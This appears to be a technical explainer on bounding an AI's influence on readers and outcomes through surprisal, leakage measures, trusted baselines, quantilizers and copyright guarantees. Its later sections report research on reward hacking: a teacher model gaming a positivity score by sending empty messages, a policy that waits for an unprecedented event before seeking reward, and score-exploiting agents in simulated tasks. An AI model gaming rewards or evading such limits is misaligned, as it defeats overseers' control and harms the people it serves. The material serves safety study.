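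Later processing can also break a limit that holds only for most outputs. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) describes a channel with four outputs. Two leak 2 bits each but appear only 5% of the time each, and the other two leak 0.15 bits each. An operator could truthfully promise that leakage stays at or below 0.15 bits 90% of the time. If someone then merges each rare output with a common one, the two merged outputs leak 0.26 bits each, so leakage always exceeds 0.15 bits. A promise that 90% of an AI's answers are nearly uninformative could fail in the same way once another program summarises them. A limit that holds for every output doesn't have this problem. For limits that hold only for most outputs, the paper proposes an "envelope", which is the lowest limit that still holds with the promised probability after any later processing.

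All these figures depend on the observer's starting probabilities. Local differential privacy avoids this dependence by limiting how much more likely any output is under one input than under another. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) presents pointwise maximal leakage as a generalisation of this standard. The screening AI refers 80% of ill patients and 8.9% of healthy ones, a ratio of nine. "Refer" can therefore raise a doctor's probability of illness by at most a factor of nine, whatever it was before. The calculation needs the AI's referral rates instead of the doctor's expectations. It gives no limit for the green light, because fault 1 never produces green.

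### Readers who don't follow Bayes' rule

The ceiling is guaranteed only for a reader whose probabilities are consistent and who updates them by Bayes' rule. Real readers may not meet either condition. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of being ill, and the AI refers the patient, an answer with a probability of 0.16. The ceiling on the doctor's confidence that the patient is ill is then 62.5%, and the correct figure is 50%. But if the doctor knows that the AI refers 80% of ill patients and mistakes this for the probability that a referred patient is ill, the doctor's confidence rises to 80%, which is above the ceiling. An AI could exploit such mistakes, so the ceiling holds for any AI, however clever, only if the reader doesn't make them.

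The reader's probabilities must also be consistent. A reader who gives a hypothesis a 10% chance of being true, and a 90% chance of producing the answer if it is true, must give the answer a probability of at least 9%. If the reader says the answer was only 5% likely, the ceiling of 20 calculated from that figure is meaningless.

A perfectly consistent reader would also know every logical consequence of what they know. An ideal Bayesian thief would give the correct primes a probability of 1 and learn nothing from the AI. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the real thief's uncertainty. An argument or a proof raises the same problem, since it changes the reader's mind by showing what already followed from what the reader knew.

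An answer can also introduce an idea the reader had never considered. If the AI recommends a fifth treatment, the doctor may not have assigned a probability to the answer or to the hypothesis that this treatment is best, so there is no probability to multiply.

The ceiling depends on the reader. If a colleague expected "C" with a probability of 0.5, the same answer can multiply the colleague's probabilities by at most two, not 20. Having extra information doesn't always reduce how much an answer can change a reader's probabilities. In an example from Saeidian and colleagues, an output leaks 0.26 bits to an observer with no other clue, but 0.15 or 0.32 bits to an observer who has already seen a related clue, depending on what the clue was.

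### Measuring what readers expect

Using the ceiling requires finding out what the reader expected. Shannon tried this in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by having people guess a text letter by letter, telling them whether each guess was right until they found the letter. The number of guesses shows how predictable each letter was. For readers who had seen the previous 100 letters, he estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

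Guesses reveal only the order in which a reader ranks the letters. A reader who is 99% sure the next letter is U and one who thinks U is the most likely letter at 30% both guess U first. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced guesses with bets. Their subjects divided their capital among 27 symbols, the letters and the space, and received 27 times their stake on the right one. Placing half the capital on the right symbol multiplied it by 13.5, while spreading it evenly left it unchanged. Capital grows fastest in the long run when the stakes match the bettor's probabilities, so the stakes reveal those probabilities. Cover and King estimated the entropy of English at about 1.3 bits per letter.

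Psychologists who study reading mostly use a simpler method, the *cloze task*, in which many people supply the next word of an unfinished sentence. The share who give a word serves as its probability. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with 216 sets of three sentences, in which the context makes the same word highly, moderately or barely predictable. In one set the word is "glasses", and the sentences begin "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", "She looks very different when she has to wear" and "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". Across all the sets, people supplied the intended word about 91%, 20% and 1% of the time. Those probabilities give surprisals of 0.14, 2.3 and 6.6 bits. The ceilings, which are one divided by each probability, are 1.1, 5 and 100.

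The method works poorly for improbable words, which are the ones with high ceilings. The datasets that Nair and Oh analysed have about 40 to 90 responses per item, so a word that one reader in 1,000 would expect usually doesn't appear. To avoid probabilities of zero, researchers add a small amount to every count. With 40 responses, the adjustments that Nair and Oh tried give a word that nobody produced between 6.5 and 11 bits, which puts the ceiling between a factor of 90 and one of about 2,000. The choice of adjustment hardly affected how well the figures predicted reading times, so researchers can't use reading times to tell which is right.

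A cloze figure also describes a group. If 20% of people write "glasses", everyone in the group may have thought it 20% likely, or one in five may have been sure of it.

### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Language models give every word a probability, even rare ones, so many researchers now use them in place of human responses. There is strong evidence that model surprisal reflects something in readers. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which surprisal predicted reading times in eleven languages. Across more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets, each extra bit of surprisal added about the same amount of reading time. Nair and Oh found that surprisal from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, predicted reading times better than cloze responses on four of six measures, with no significant difference on the other two. Based on their experiments,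 they attributed the advantage to the model's finer probabilities, especially for rare words and words with similar meanings.

However, a model that predicts text better is often a worse stand-in for a human reader. Within a family of models, the larger ones usually predict reading times less well. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026) reviews explanations, including that large models predict rare words more accurately than people can. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same trend in brain scans.

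In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) argue that reading speed depends mainly on simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. They compared three families of models at many stages of training, using eye-tracking data from two collections of texts. The more closely a model's surprisals matched these two-word statistics, the better they matched the time readers first spent on each word, with a correlation of at least 0.967 across the models in each family. In one family, the fit to reading times peaked after training on about 2 billion of the 300 billion words and word pieces. The eyes may move on before the reader has fully understood the context. Michaelov and Levy note that better models do match some other measures of language processing more closely.

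Larger models are also better at predicting which words people produce. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models with at least 100 human responses to each of 3,085 unfinished sentences. The best model had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and its probabilities correlated at 0.49 with the human ones. For words that 75% of people gave, the model's probability was only about 0.25. The model's figure is equivalent to 2 bits and a ceiling of 4, while the human figure is equivalent to 0.4 bits and a ceiling of 1.3.

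An error in this direction is safe because it makes the ceiling too high, but the opposite error makes the ceiling too low to be a real limit. If a model gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the reader would have given it 0.01, the model's ceiling is 10 and the reader's is 100. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) studies a possible example, garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which readers first misinterpret and then have to reread. Models underestimate how much these sentences slow readers down. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that a suitable model's surprisals can account for the slowdown, so the problem may be with the models that researchers usually test.

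Reading times can't show whether a model's number of bits is right. Researchers fit a line that converts surprisal into milliseconds, so if a model's surprisals were all twice the reader's, the fitted slope would halve and the predictions would be just as good. But a word with 5 bits for the reader would have 10 bits under the model, and the ceiling calculated from the model would be 1,024 instead of 32.

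These studies also concern the next word in a story or a news article, while the doctor needs to know how likely the AI was to recommend treatment C. The direct way to find out is to have the doctor bet on the four treatments before the AI answers. That can work for a probability like 0.05, which someone can check against a few hundred of the doctor's earlier predictions. Distinguishing a probability of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 would take many thousands of predictions, and the ceilings for those two probabilities differ by a factor of ten.

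## Can a trusted source of answers supply the distribution?

The ceiling from a reader's expectations applies only to beliefs, but a patient's family cares more about whether the patient survives. Some sources of answers have long track records, which suggests using their probabilities instead of the reader's. The *baseline distribution* is the set of probabilities that a trusted source, such as a panel of clinicians or an older AI model, would give each answer, and it leads to a limit on outcomes.

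### A limit on outcomes

Write Q(a) for the probability that the source gives the answer a, and P_Q(E) for the probability of some harm E when people act on the source's answers. This second figure is the base rate of harm. The influence bound for a model's own sampling distribution carries over to the source, because the base rate must again be at least Q(a) × P(E | a):

P(E | a) ≤ P_Q(E) / Q(a) = P_Q(E) × 2^s,

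where s is the answer's surprisal under the baseline distribution.

In the four-treatments case, the clinicians recommend "C" once in 1,000 cases. If 1 in 100,000 of all the patients they advise dies from the recommended treatment, then at most 1 in 100 of the patients who follow "C" can die from it. If more did, deaths from "C" alone would exceed 1 in 100,000 of all the patients advised. By the same reasoning, if the clinicians give an answer half the time, at most 2 in 100,000 of the patients who follow it can die from it.

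The clinicians' probabilities give a factor of 1,000, compared with only 1 from a deterministic model's own probabilities. But there may be good evidence that the base rate is tiny in the clinicians' case, whereas it could already be 60% in the model's.

### When the AI's "C" differs from the clinicians' "C"

The derivation uses the same P(E | a) for the source and the AI, so the answer's effects must not depend on who gave it. This condition can fail if a colleague would question a clinician who recommends "C" and catch a mistake, but might follow the AI without asking. If such questions prevent nine in ten of the deaths that "C" would otherwise cause, the limit for the AI is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100. A hospital could reduce the difference by passing on every recommendation in the same format, without revealing where it came from.

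The condition also fails if the AI picks its answer using knowledge that the source lacks. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a gene variant that makes treatment C fatal, and the clinicians can't test for it. They recommend "C" to 1 patient in 1,000, with or without the variant, so it kills 1 patient in 100,000, and these deaths make up the whole base rate. An AI that can infer the variant from medical records could recommend "C" only to patients who have it. The treatment's effect on a given patient doesn't depend on who recommends it, but every patient who got that answer from the AI would die, although the calculated limit is 1 in 100.

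The inequality does hold for each group of patients separately. Among patients with the variant, the clinicians' base rate is 1 in 1,000, and dividing it by Q("C") gives a limit of 100%, which is correct but rules nothing out. A weaker limit holds for all patients together. Of all the patients the AI advises, at most 1 in 100 can both get the answer "C" and die from it, and the AI in the example reaches this limit. The proof requires only that the clinicians' choice doesn't depend on the variant, so the patients to whom they recommend "C" are a fair sample of all patients.

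### Long answers and answer classes

Like the ceiling on beliefs, the limit is uninformative for long text. Suppose the AI writes a 300-token letter recommending treatment C, and each token has a surprisal of one bit under the baseline distribution. The letter's surprisal is 300 bits, so the factor is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. The limit is then below 100% only if the base rate is below about 5 × 10^−91, and no track record could establish a rate that low.

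Answer classes can again repair this. If every letter that recommends C has the same effect, P(E | a) is the same for all of them, and the derivation works with the probability of the whole class:

P(E | a) ≤ P_Q(E) / Q(class of a).

The clinicians' letters recommending C have a total probability of 1 in 1,000, so the limit is again 1 in 100, however long the letter is.

But the letters may not all have the same effect. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the clinicians' letters recommending C has a misplaced decimal point in the dose, and the error is fatal. It causes one death in 10 million cases, too few to notice in the base rate. The limit of 1 in 100 holds on average for letters that the clinicians write, but an AI could write the letter with the error every time. If the faulty letters are put in their own class, that class has a probability of 1 in 10 million and a limit of 100%. Classes need to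 be narrow enough that the worst member is hardly worse than the average one, but narrowing them raises the limits.

An operator can enforce the classes instead of assuming them. A trusted program could read the AI's letter and pass on only the name of the treatment, so the doctor never sees a dose or an argument from the AI. But the doctor also loses the explanation, which may have been why they asked.

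### Limiting the ratio for every answer

Another repair is to limit the model's behaviour as a whole. Let M(a) be the probability that the AI model gives the answer a, and suppose that for every possible answer

M(a) ≤ λ × Q(a).

Multiplying both sides by P(E | a) and adding up over all answers gives

P_M(E) ≤ λ × P_Q(E).

The length of the text no longer matters. With λ = 1,024 (ten bits), a letter that has probability 2^−300 under the source can have probability up to 2^−290 under the model. The model can cause harm at most 1,024 times as often as the source, so a base rate of 1 in 100,000 becomes at most about 1%. If the model always gives the same answer, M(a) = 1 and λ must be at least 1/Q(a), which gives the limit for a single answer again.

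A ratio limit also works when the AI has more information than the source, as long as the limit holds for each patient separately. With λ = 10, the model could recommend "C" to at most 1 in 100 of the patients with the dangerous variant, since the clinicians recommend it to 1 in 1,000. Those recommendations would kill at most 1 in 10,000 of all patients.

However, a ratio limit doesn't limit how much harm a particular answer does once it is given. With λ = 2, a model could give an answer that is certain to kill, as often as once in a million runs, if the source gives it once in two million.

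*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) gives an extreme example. A source writes two binary digits. The first is 1 with a probability of one in a million, and in that case the second is 1 with a probability of one in a thousand. Otherwise, the source writes "00". A program draws two outputs from the source and keeps one, preferring "11" to "00" and "00" to "10". This at most doubles the probability of any output. But among outputs that start with 1, the share whose second digit is also 1 rises from 0.1% to 99.95%. The example refutes a limit stated in an earlier draft of the paper.

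### Picking from the source's own answers

The simplest way to guarantee a ratio limit is to take n drafts from the trusted source and let the AI pick one. The AI can deliver the answer a only if at least one draft is a, and the probability of that is at most n × Q(a). So λ = n, however the AI chooses. Picking from 64 drafts gives a limit of six bits, and picking from 1,024 gives ten.

A *quantilizer* applies the same idea to an AI that ranks its options by a score. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper presented in 2016, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the actions that a trusted source might take,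 instead of taking the action with the highest score. This multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so q = 1/1,024 gives a ratio limit of ten bits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the trusted source to a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who optimises as hard as possible might end up choosing only from bad apples.

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the source's. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when such guarantees hold. These guarantees require a limit on how good the unscored effects of an action can be. Suppose half the source's actions have a hidden benefit of a million pounds and the other half have a hidden cost of a million. The source's average hidden cost is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 1/2 might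 pick only from the costly half. This problem doesn't arise for the probability of harm, which can't be negative.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real aim. In one, the AI controlled a hopping robot that was supposed to move forward, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward. Systems that simply maximised the score exploited such flaws in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. The hopping task was the only one in which a quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation of human players. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were only approximate, because Carey trained them on a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games.

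A few bits of choice can greatly improve accuracy if the source sometimes gets the right answer. Vijayavallabh drew 32 answers to each of a set of school maths problems from Comma-7B, a model trained only on openly licensed text, and took the most common one. This raised the share of correct answers from 32.0% to 54.6%, with a ratio limit of only five bits. But picking among drafts rarely helps if the source lacks the relevant fact. On trivia questions, this approach got 19.0% right, compared with 61.8% for a method that in effect used a stronger model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that limiting how hard a system optimises would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure.

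### Copyright and near access-freeness

Researchers have also developed ratio limits for copyright, where the harm is that a model reproduces a protected work from its training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare the model with a "safe" model that had no access to the work C. They call a model *k-near access-free* if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

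log2( p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x) ) ≤ k.

(They also consider other ways of measuring the difference.) Adding up the probabilities of all outputs substantially similar to C shows that the model produces one of them at most 2^k times as often as the safe model does. These outputs form an answer class, so the limit covers close paraphrases as well as exact copies.

The safe model can reproduce C only by accident, which becomes exponentially less likely as the work gets longer. If a passage has a surprisal of 231 bits under the safe model, a ten-bit ratio limit still keeps its probability to at most 2^−221. The exception is a prompt that contains the passage and asks for a copy, because the safe model would also reproduce it with probability close to 1.

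To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in half, with each protected work in only one half, and train a model on each. For every output, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale these lower values to add up to 1. In their example, each model outputs a different memorised work half the time, and otherwise the two models have the same output distribution. The model that didn't memorise a work gives it zero probability, so the combined model never outputs either work. Every other output becomes twice as likely as before, so k is 1 bit.

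The value of k depends on how much the two models disagree:

k ≤ −log2(1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outputs. A distance of 0.5 gives 1 bit, and a distance of 0.999 gives 10. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) warns that the distance can approach 1 even when the models differ substantially on only a few tokens, which makes the guarantee too weak to matter.

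Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-freeness doesn't prevent verbatim copying. One reason is that the limit applies to a single prompt. Cohen constructs a model that satisfies the definition for any k above zero but reveals a little of its training data with each answer. A user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all of it.

Cohen's other construction uses a single prompt and exploits the fact that the method of Vyas and colleagues allows a different k for each prompt. A user describes the ideas of a book, which copyright doesn't protect, and the model returns the book word for word. A request for rhyming advice on getting through life, for example, could produce the whole of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The guarantee doesn't prevent this because k is too large for that prompt. Cohen accepts that the approach may still give useful protection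 in many natural settings. Some legal scholars reject the approach altogether, because a defendant who copied from the plaintiff can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else.

The problem with repeated questions also affects medical advice. If the AI picks each answer from 64 drafts, every answer adds six bits to the limit on the whole series. Vijayavallabh calculates that after 38 answers, the total nearly equals the surprisal of a typical 50-token protected passage. After that, the guarantee would fail if whatever picks the drafts were secretly working with the user.

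### Why a limit on the average is weaker

Many methods limit the average of the log-ratio instead of its largest value. This average is the *KL divergence*,

KL(M‖Q) = Σ M(a) log2( M(a) / Q(a) ),

where the sum runs over all answers. It is convenient for language models because the averages for successive tokens add up to the average for the whole text. But a model can stay close to the source on most answers and use its entire allowance on a few harmful ones. The table shows the highest probability of harm that each kind of limit permits when it is set at ten bits.

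| Base rate of harm | Log-ratio at most ten bits for every answer | Log-ratio at most ten bits on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 66% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 37% |
| 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^27 | 10.5% |

In the last row, the model behaves like the source about nine times in ten and causes the harm the rest of the time. The harmful answers have a log-ratio of nearly 100 bits, but the average over all answers is only 10. As Vijayavallabh notes, an allowance of half the harm's surprisal still permits the harm about half the time. If the allowance is as large as the harm's surprisal, neither kind of limit excludes anything, as in the first row.

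Vyas and colleagues prove that a limit on the average works almost as well as a ratio limit if the log-ratio is nearly always close to its average. But the probability of an exception adds to the limit on harm. If exceptions occur 1% of the time, that limit can't fall below 1%, however small the base rate is.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses an average limit to reduce copying. The method combines the next-token probabilities of a safe model and a stronger but risky one. It stays as close to the risky model as a per-token allowance for KL divergence from the safe model permits, and saves any unused allowance for later tokens. Across six pairs of models, it closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one.

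However, the total allowance grows with the length of the answer. Vijayavallabh examined a setting of 4.3 bits per token used by He and colleagues. It allows about 866 bits for a 200-token answer, while the typical 50-token protected passage has a surprisal of 231 bits under the safe model. The guarantee would therefore hold even if the model recited the passage every time, so it doesn't explain the measured 75% reduction. By contrast, picking from 64 drafts by the safe model guarantees that the probability of reciting the same passage is below 10^−67.

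That guarantee depends on the safe model being safe. When Vijayavallabh deliberately trained safe models on the protected passages, picking from 64 drafts made them copy up to seven times as often as with a single draft. The ratio limit allows an increase of up to 64 times.

Reinforcement learning for chat models often uses a KL penalty. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the model that does best under this rule:

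M(a) ∝ Q(a) × exp( R(a) / β ),

where R(a) is the reward for the answer a. If rewards range from 0 to 1, no answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of e^(1/β). So this ideal model does obey a ratio limit, even though the penalty applies only to the average. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, or 14.4 bits, but with β = 0.01 it is about 10^43. Real training may not reach the ideal model, and then even this limit isn't guaranteed.

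### Imitations of a trusted source

Having a panel of clinicians write thousands of drafts is rarely practical, so the trusted source is often a model trained to imitate people. An imitator can give too much probability to things those people would never do. Suppose the clinicians would never recommend a certain drug combination, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because nothing in its training data rules it out. A system with a ten-bit ratio limit relative to the imitator could then recommend the combination every time.

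In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this problem is worst in new situations. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how a person behaves and favours those with short programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts whatever behaviour earns the highest possible reward. The variant's program is only slightly longer if the event and the reward are simple to describe. Because the event has never happened, no data can distinguish the two hypotheses, and the imitator has to give the variant some weight. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, it gets at least about a millionth of the original's weight. A system trained to maximise reward can therefore wait for the event and then switch to reward-seeking behaviour,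 which adds roughly 20 bits of KL divergence.

More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that is still unprecedented increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They acknowledge that no real system is an ideal imitator and that current systems are too weak to fully show the predicted failure.

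They did find part of the pattern in an experiment. A language model played a teacher chatting with a student, and it was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. The same kind of model, without the extra training, wrote the student's replies and served as the imitator. The teacher had a KL allowance of 14.4 or 28.9 bits over the whole conversation. With the larger allowance, it learned to send empty messages, because the student then also replied with nothing, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time. The first few empty messages used most of the KL. After those, the imitator also gave further empty messages a high probability, so sending more added almost no KL. When another model compared transcripts, it judged the original model the better teacher 88.7% of the time.

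If the imitator's probabilities matched those of real people, the smaller allowance would imply that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." Cohen and colleagues doubt that it happens even that often. They propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any hypothesis that is still plausible. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help the rest of the time. If the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person would, so a limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

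### Choosing a source and estimating its probabilities

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews ways to measure in bits how strongly something steers the world, compared with a default distribution of outcomes. A commenter objected that working out the default is "the entire problem", because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. This choice is less of a problem for the outcome limit. If "C" has the same effect whoever recommends it, every source gives a valid limit, though a poor choice gives a weaker one, so one can use the lowest. Suppose specialists recommend "C" to 1 in 50 of the same patients and also have a base rate of 1 in 100,000. The limit then falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000.

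Errors in the estimates can make the limit on the probability of harm false. If a source gives 10,000 answers and none leads to harm, the base rate of harm is at most about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, because at a higher rate a run of 10,000 harmless answers would happen less than 5% of the time. Ten bits multiply that rate by 2^10, or 1,024, which gives a limit of about 30%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 307,000 harmless answers.

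Vijayavallabh gives the general formula 3n/N for the ratio limit from picking among n drafts, where N is the number of harmless trials. With 64 drafts, a limit of 1% takes 19,200 trials. The result applies only to the prompts tested. A program can generate 19,200 texts and check them for copying in an afternoon, but trials of medical advice require following real patients for months or years.

The limit for a single answer also requires an estimate of Q(a), and an estimate that is too high makes the limit too low. If the clinicians recommend "C" in 10 of 10,000 cases, the best estimate is 1 in 1,000, but the true probability could be as low as about 5.4 in 10,000. With the same 10,000 harmless trials, the limit would then rise from 0.3 to 0.55. If "C" never appears in the sample, its true probability could be arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no limit. Picking from drafts avoids this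 problem because the operator knows n and doesn't have to estimate Q(a).

When both estimates come from the same cases, the calculation adds no information. The 10,000 harmless cases include ten patients who followed "C" without harm. From those ten alone, we can conclude with 95% confidence that "C" harms at most about 26% of patients, which is slightly lower than the 30% limit from the base rate.

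The base rate helps when there is much more evidence about outcomes than about individual answers. A hospital network might know that 300,000 patients followed its clinicians' advice without the harm in question, but have records of the advice for only 10,000 of them. The 300,000 cases support a base rate of at most 1 in 100,000. If "C" appears ten times in the 10,000 records, the cautious estimate for Q("C") is 5.4 in 10,000, and the limit for "C" is about 1.8%.

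## Can counting the possible answers replace the choice of a distribution?

Even with 10,000 records, the hospital could only roughly estimate how often its clinicians recommend "C". Counting the permitted answers requires no such estimate. If an operator lets an AI answer only "A", "B", "C" or "D", there are four possible answers, whatever anyone expected the AI to recommend. The count limits how much information the answers can convey on average, but deriving a limit on harm from it requires a distribution again.

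### What the length of a list limits

A source that picks among N answers has an entropy of at most log2(N) bits, whatever its probabilities. The proof relies on the fact that the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average:

H = Σ p log2(1/p) ≤ log2( Σ p × 1/p ) = log2(N).

Each answer adds p × 1/p = 1 to the last sum, so the probabilities cancel and only the number of answers remains. The mutual information between an answer and anything else can't exceed the answer's entropy, so no source can send more than log2(N) bits per answer on average.

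| Permitted answers | N | Limit (bits per answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Four treatments | 4 | 2 |
| A catalogue of 1,000 drugs | 1,000 | 9.97 |
| 100 free tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^500 | about 1,660 |

Also allowing answers shorter than 100 tokens would add only about 0.00001 bits to the last row. The limit is far above the typical entropy of a chat model's answers. Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 2.17 after post-training, which gives 100 tokens an entropy of about 112 bits.

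The limit depends only on the list of possible answers, and a single answer's surprisal can exceed it, as "C" does under the clinicians' probabilities. Suppose the list is "yes" and "no", and a reader gives "no" a probability of 1 in 1,000, so that a "no" has a surprisal of about 10 bits. If the AI says "no" as rarely as the reader expects, the average surprisal is only 0.011 bits per answer. If it says "no" half the time, the average is about 5 bits. This is consistent with the proof, which uses the same probabilities to calculate the surprisals and to average them. The reader's extra surprisal comes from misjudging how often the AI says "no", and the answers still can't convey more than 1 bit each, on average, about the world.

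### Four times as likely as what?

The number of possible answers can also limit outcomes. Suppose treatment C is fatal for 1 patient in 100 and treatment A for a different 1 in 200, while B and D are safe for everyone. The doctors can't tell which patients are vulnerable. If they picked one of the four treatments at random, with equal chances, 0.375% of patients would die. An AI that knew everything about every patient and tried to do as much harm as possible could give each vulnerable patient the treatment that kills them. It would then kill 1.5% of patients, which is exactly four times as many and the most it could kill with these four answers.

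The general proof is short. The AI can cause a harm E only if at least one answer on the list would cause it in the circumstances. The probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate answers:

P_AI(E) ≤ Σ P(E if the answer is a) = N × P_blind(E),

where P_blind(E) is the probability of harm when someone picks uniformly from the list without knowing the circumstances. As with the limit from a trusted source, an answer's effects must not depend on who gave it.

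*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same argument in statistics. Researchers often hold back some data to test their hypotheses. If they choose each new hypothesis based on earlier tests on the same data, they can end up fitting patterns that are there by chance. Suppose the earlier results fit into ten bits, and each possible next analysis would mislead on at most 1 in a million datasets. The results can then lead to at most 1,024 different analyses, so the chance that the one the researchers run misleads them is at most about 1 in 1,000, however they choose it.

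A limit on mutual information would give much weaker protection. Dwork and colleagues note that with k bits of mutual information, an event can have a probability of k / (2 log2(1/δ)), where δ is its probability when the answer is unrelated to the data. With k = 1 and δ = 1 in a million, that is 2.5%. If there are only two possible answers, and each would cause the event 1 time in a million when given without regard to the data, the event's probability is at most 2 in a million.

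"Four times as likely" is a comparison with a base rate, here the probability under a blind uniform pick, so the person counting answers has still chosen a distribution. The limit is the same as the one from a trusted source that gives every answer a probability of 1/N. Any other blind source gives at least one of the N answers a probability below 1/N, so only the uniform source guarantees a factor of at most N for every answer.

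A uniform distribution depends on how someone divides the list. If "C" and "treatment C" are separate entries, the list has five entries and a blind pick lands on C two times in five. The blind death rate rises to 0.5% and the limit to 2.5%, although the AI's death rate still can't exceed 1.5%. Merging equivalent entries into answer classes removes this error.

The limit N × P_blind(E) is also the average number of answers on the list that would do harm if given. In the treatment example, it is 0.015 per patient. The limit constrains the probability of harm only when this average is below one, which it rarely is for free text. If one of the 10^500 possible texts were certain to persuade a doctor to give a fatal dose, the blind base rate would be at least 1 in 10^500, and the limit would be at least 100%. Adding harmless answers to the list doesn't change the limit, because N rises by the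 same factor as the base rate falls.

### Maximal leakage

The count allows for the worst AI that could use the list. If the AI's behaviour is known, *maximal leakage* gives a lower figure. Like pointwise maximal leakage, it is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing an output Y can raise an adversary's chance of guessing something about a hidden input X, but it uses the average chance over all outputs instead of the chance after one. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, prove that it equals

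L(X → Y) = log2 Σ max P(y | x),

where the sum runs over the outputs y, and the maximum for each output is over all inputs x that are possible.

The screening AI refers 80% of ill patients and 8.9% of healthy ones. The highest probability of "refer" is therefore 0.8, for an ill patient, and the highest probability of "clear" is 0.911, for a healthy one. These add up to 1.711, so the maximal leakage is log₂ 1.711, or 0.77 bits. Pointwise maximal leakage gives "refer" a factor of 5 and "clear" a factor of 1.085. The average of these factors, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is also 1.711 (0.16 × 5 + 0.84 × 1.085).

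The share of patients who are ill doesn't appear in the formula. If only 1 patient in 1,000 is ill, "refer" leaks 3.16 bits instead of 2.32, but it occurs less often, and the maximal leakage is still 0.77 bits. The input probabilities matter only in determining which inputs are possible. If nobody could be ill, the maximal leakage would be zero. The measure is therefore useful when nobody knows the adversary's starting beliefs, but it still involves distributions. An earlier definition considered only guesses at X itself and took the worst case over all input probabilities. Saeidian and colleagues note that the worst case is the uniform distribution. With half the patients ill, the chance of guessing a patient's condition rises from 50% to 85.6%, which is the same factor of 1.711.

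Each maximum in the formula is at most 1, so the sum is at most N and the leakage can't exceed log2(N). A yes-or-no answer therefore leaks at most 1 bit about anything. If the system is deterministic, the leakage equals the logarithm of the number of outputs that can occur. Under greedy decoding, a model's answer has zero surprisal for someone who knows the prompt. But if the hidden input is the patient's record, and the model gives each of the four treatments for some record, the maximal leakage is 2 bits.

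Maximal leakage is never below the mutual information and can be far above it. Issa and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. With a random 64-digit binary key, it compares two programs:

| Program | Mutual information (bits) | Chance of guessing the key | Maximal leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the whole key if it ends in three zeros, and otherwise prints "1" | 8.17 | at least 1 in 8 | 61 |
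| Always prints the first nine digits | 9 | 1 in 2^55 | 9 |

The first program looks slightly safer when measured by mutual information, even though it reveals the entire key one time in eight. Counting the possible outputs would have exposed the problem, because the first program has 2^61 + 1 and the second has only 512.

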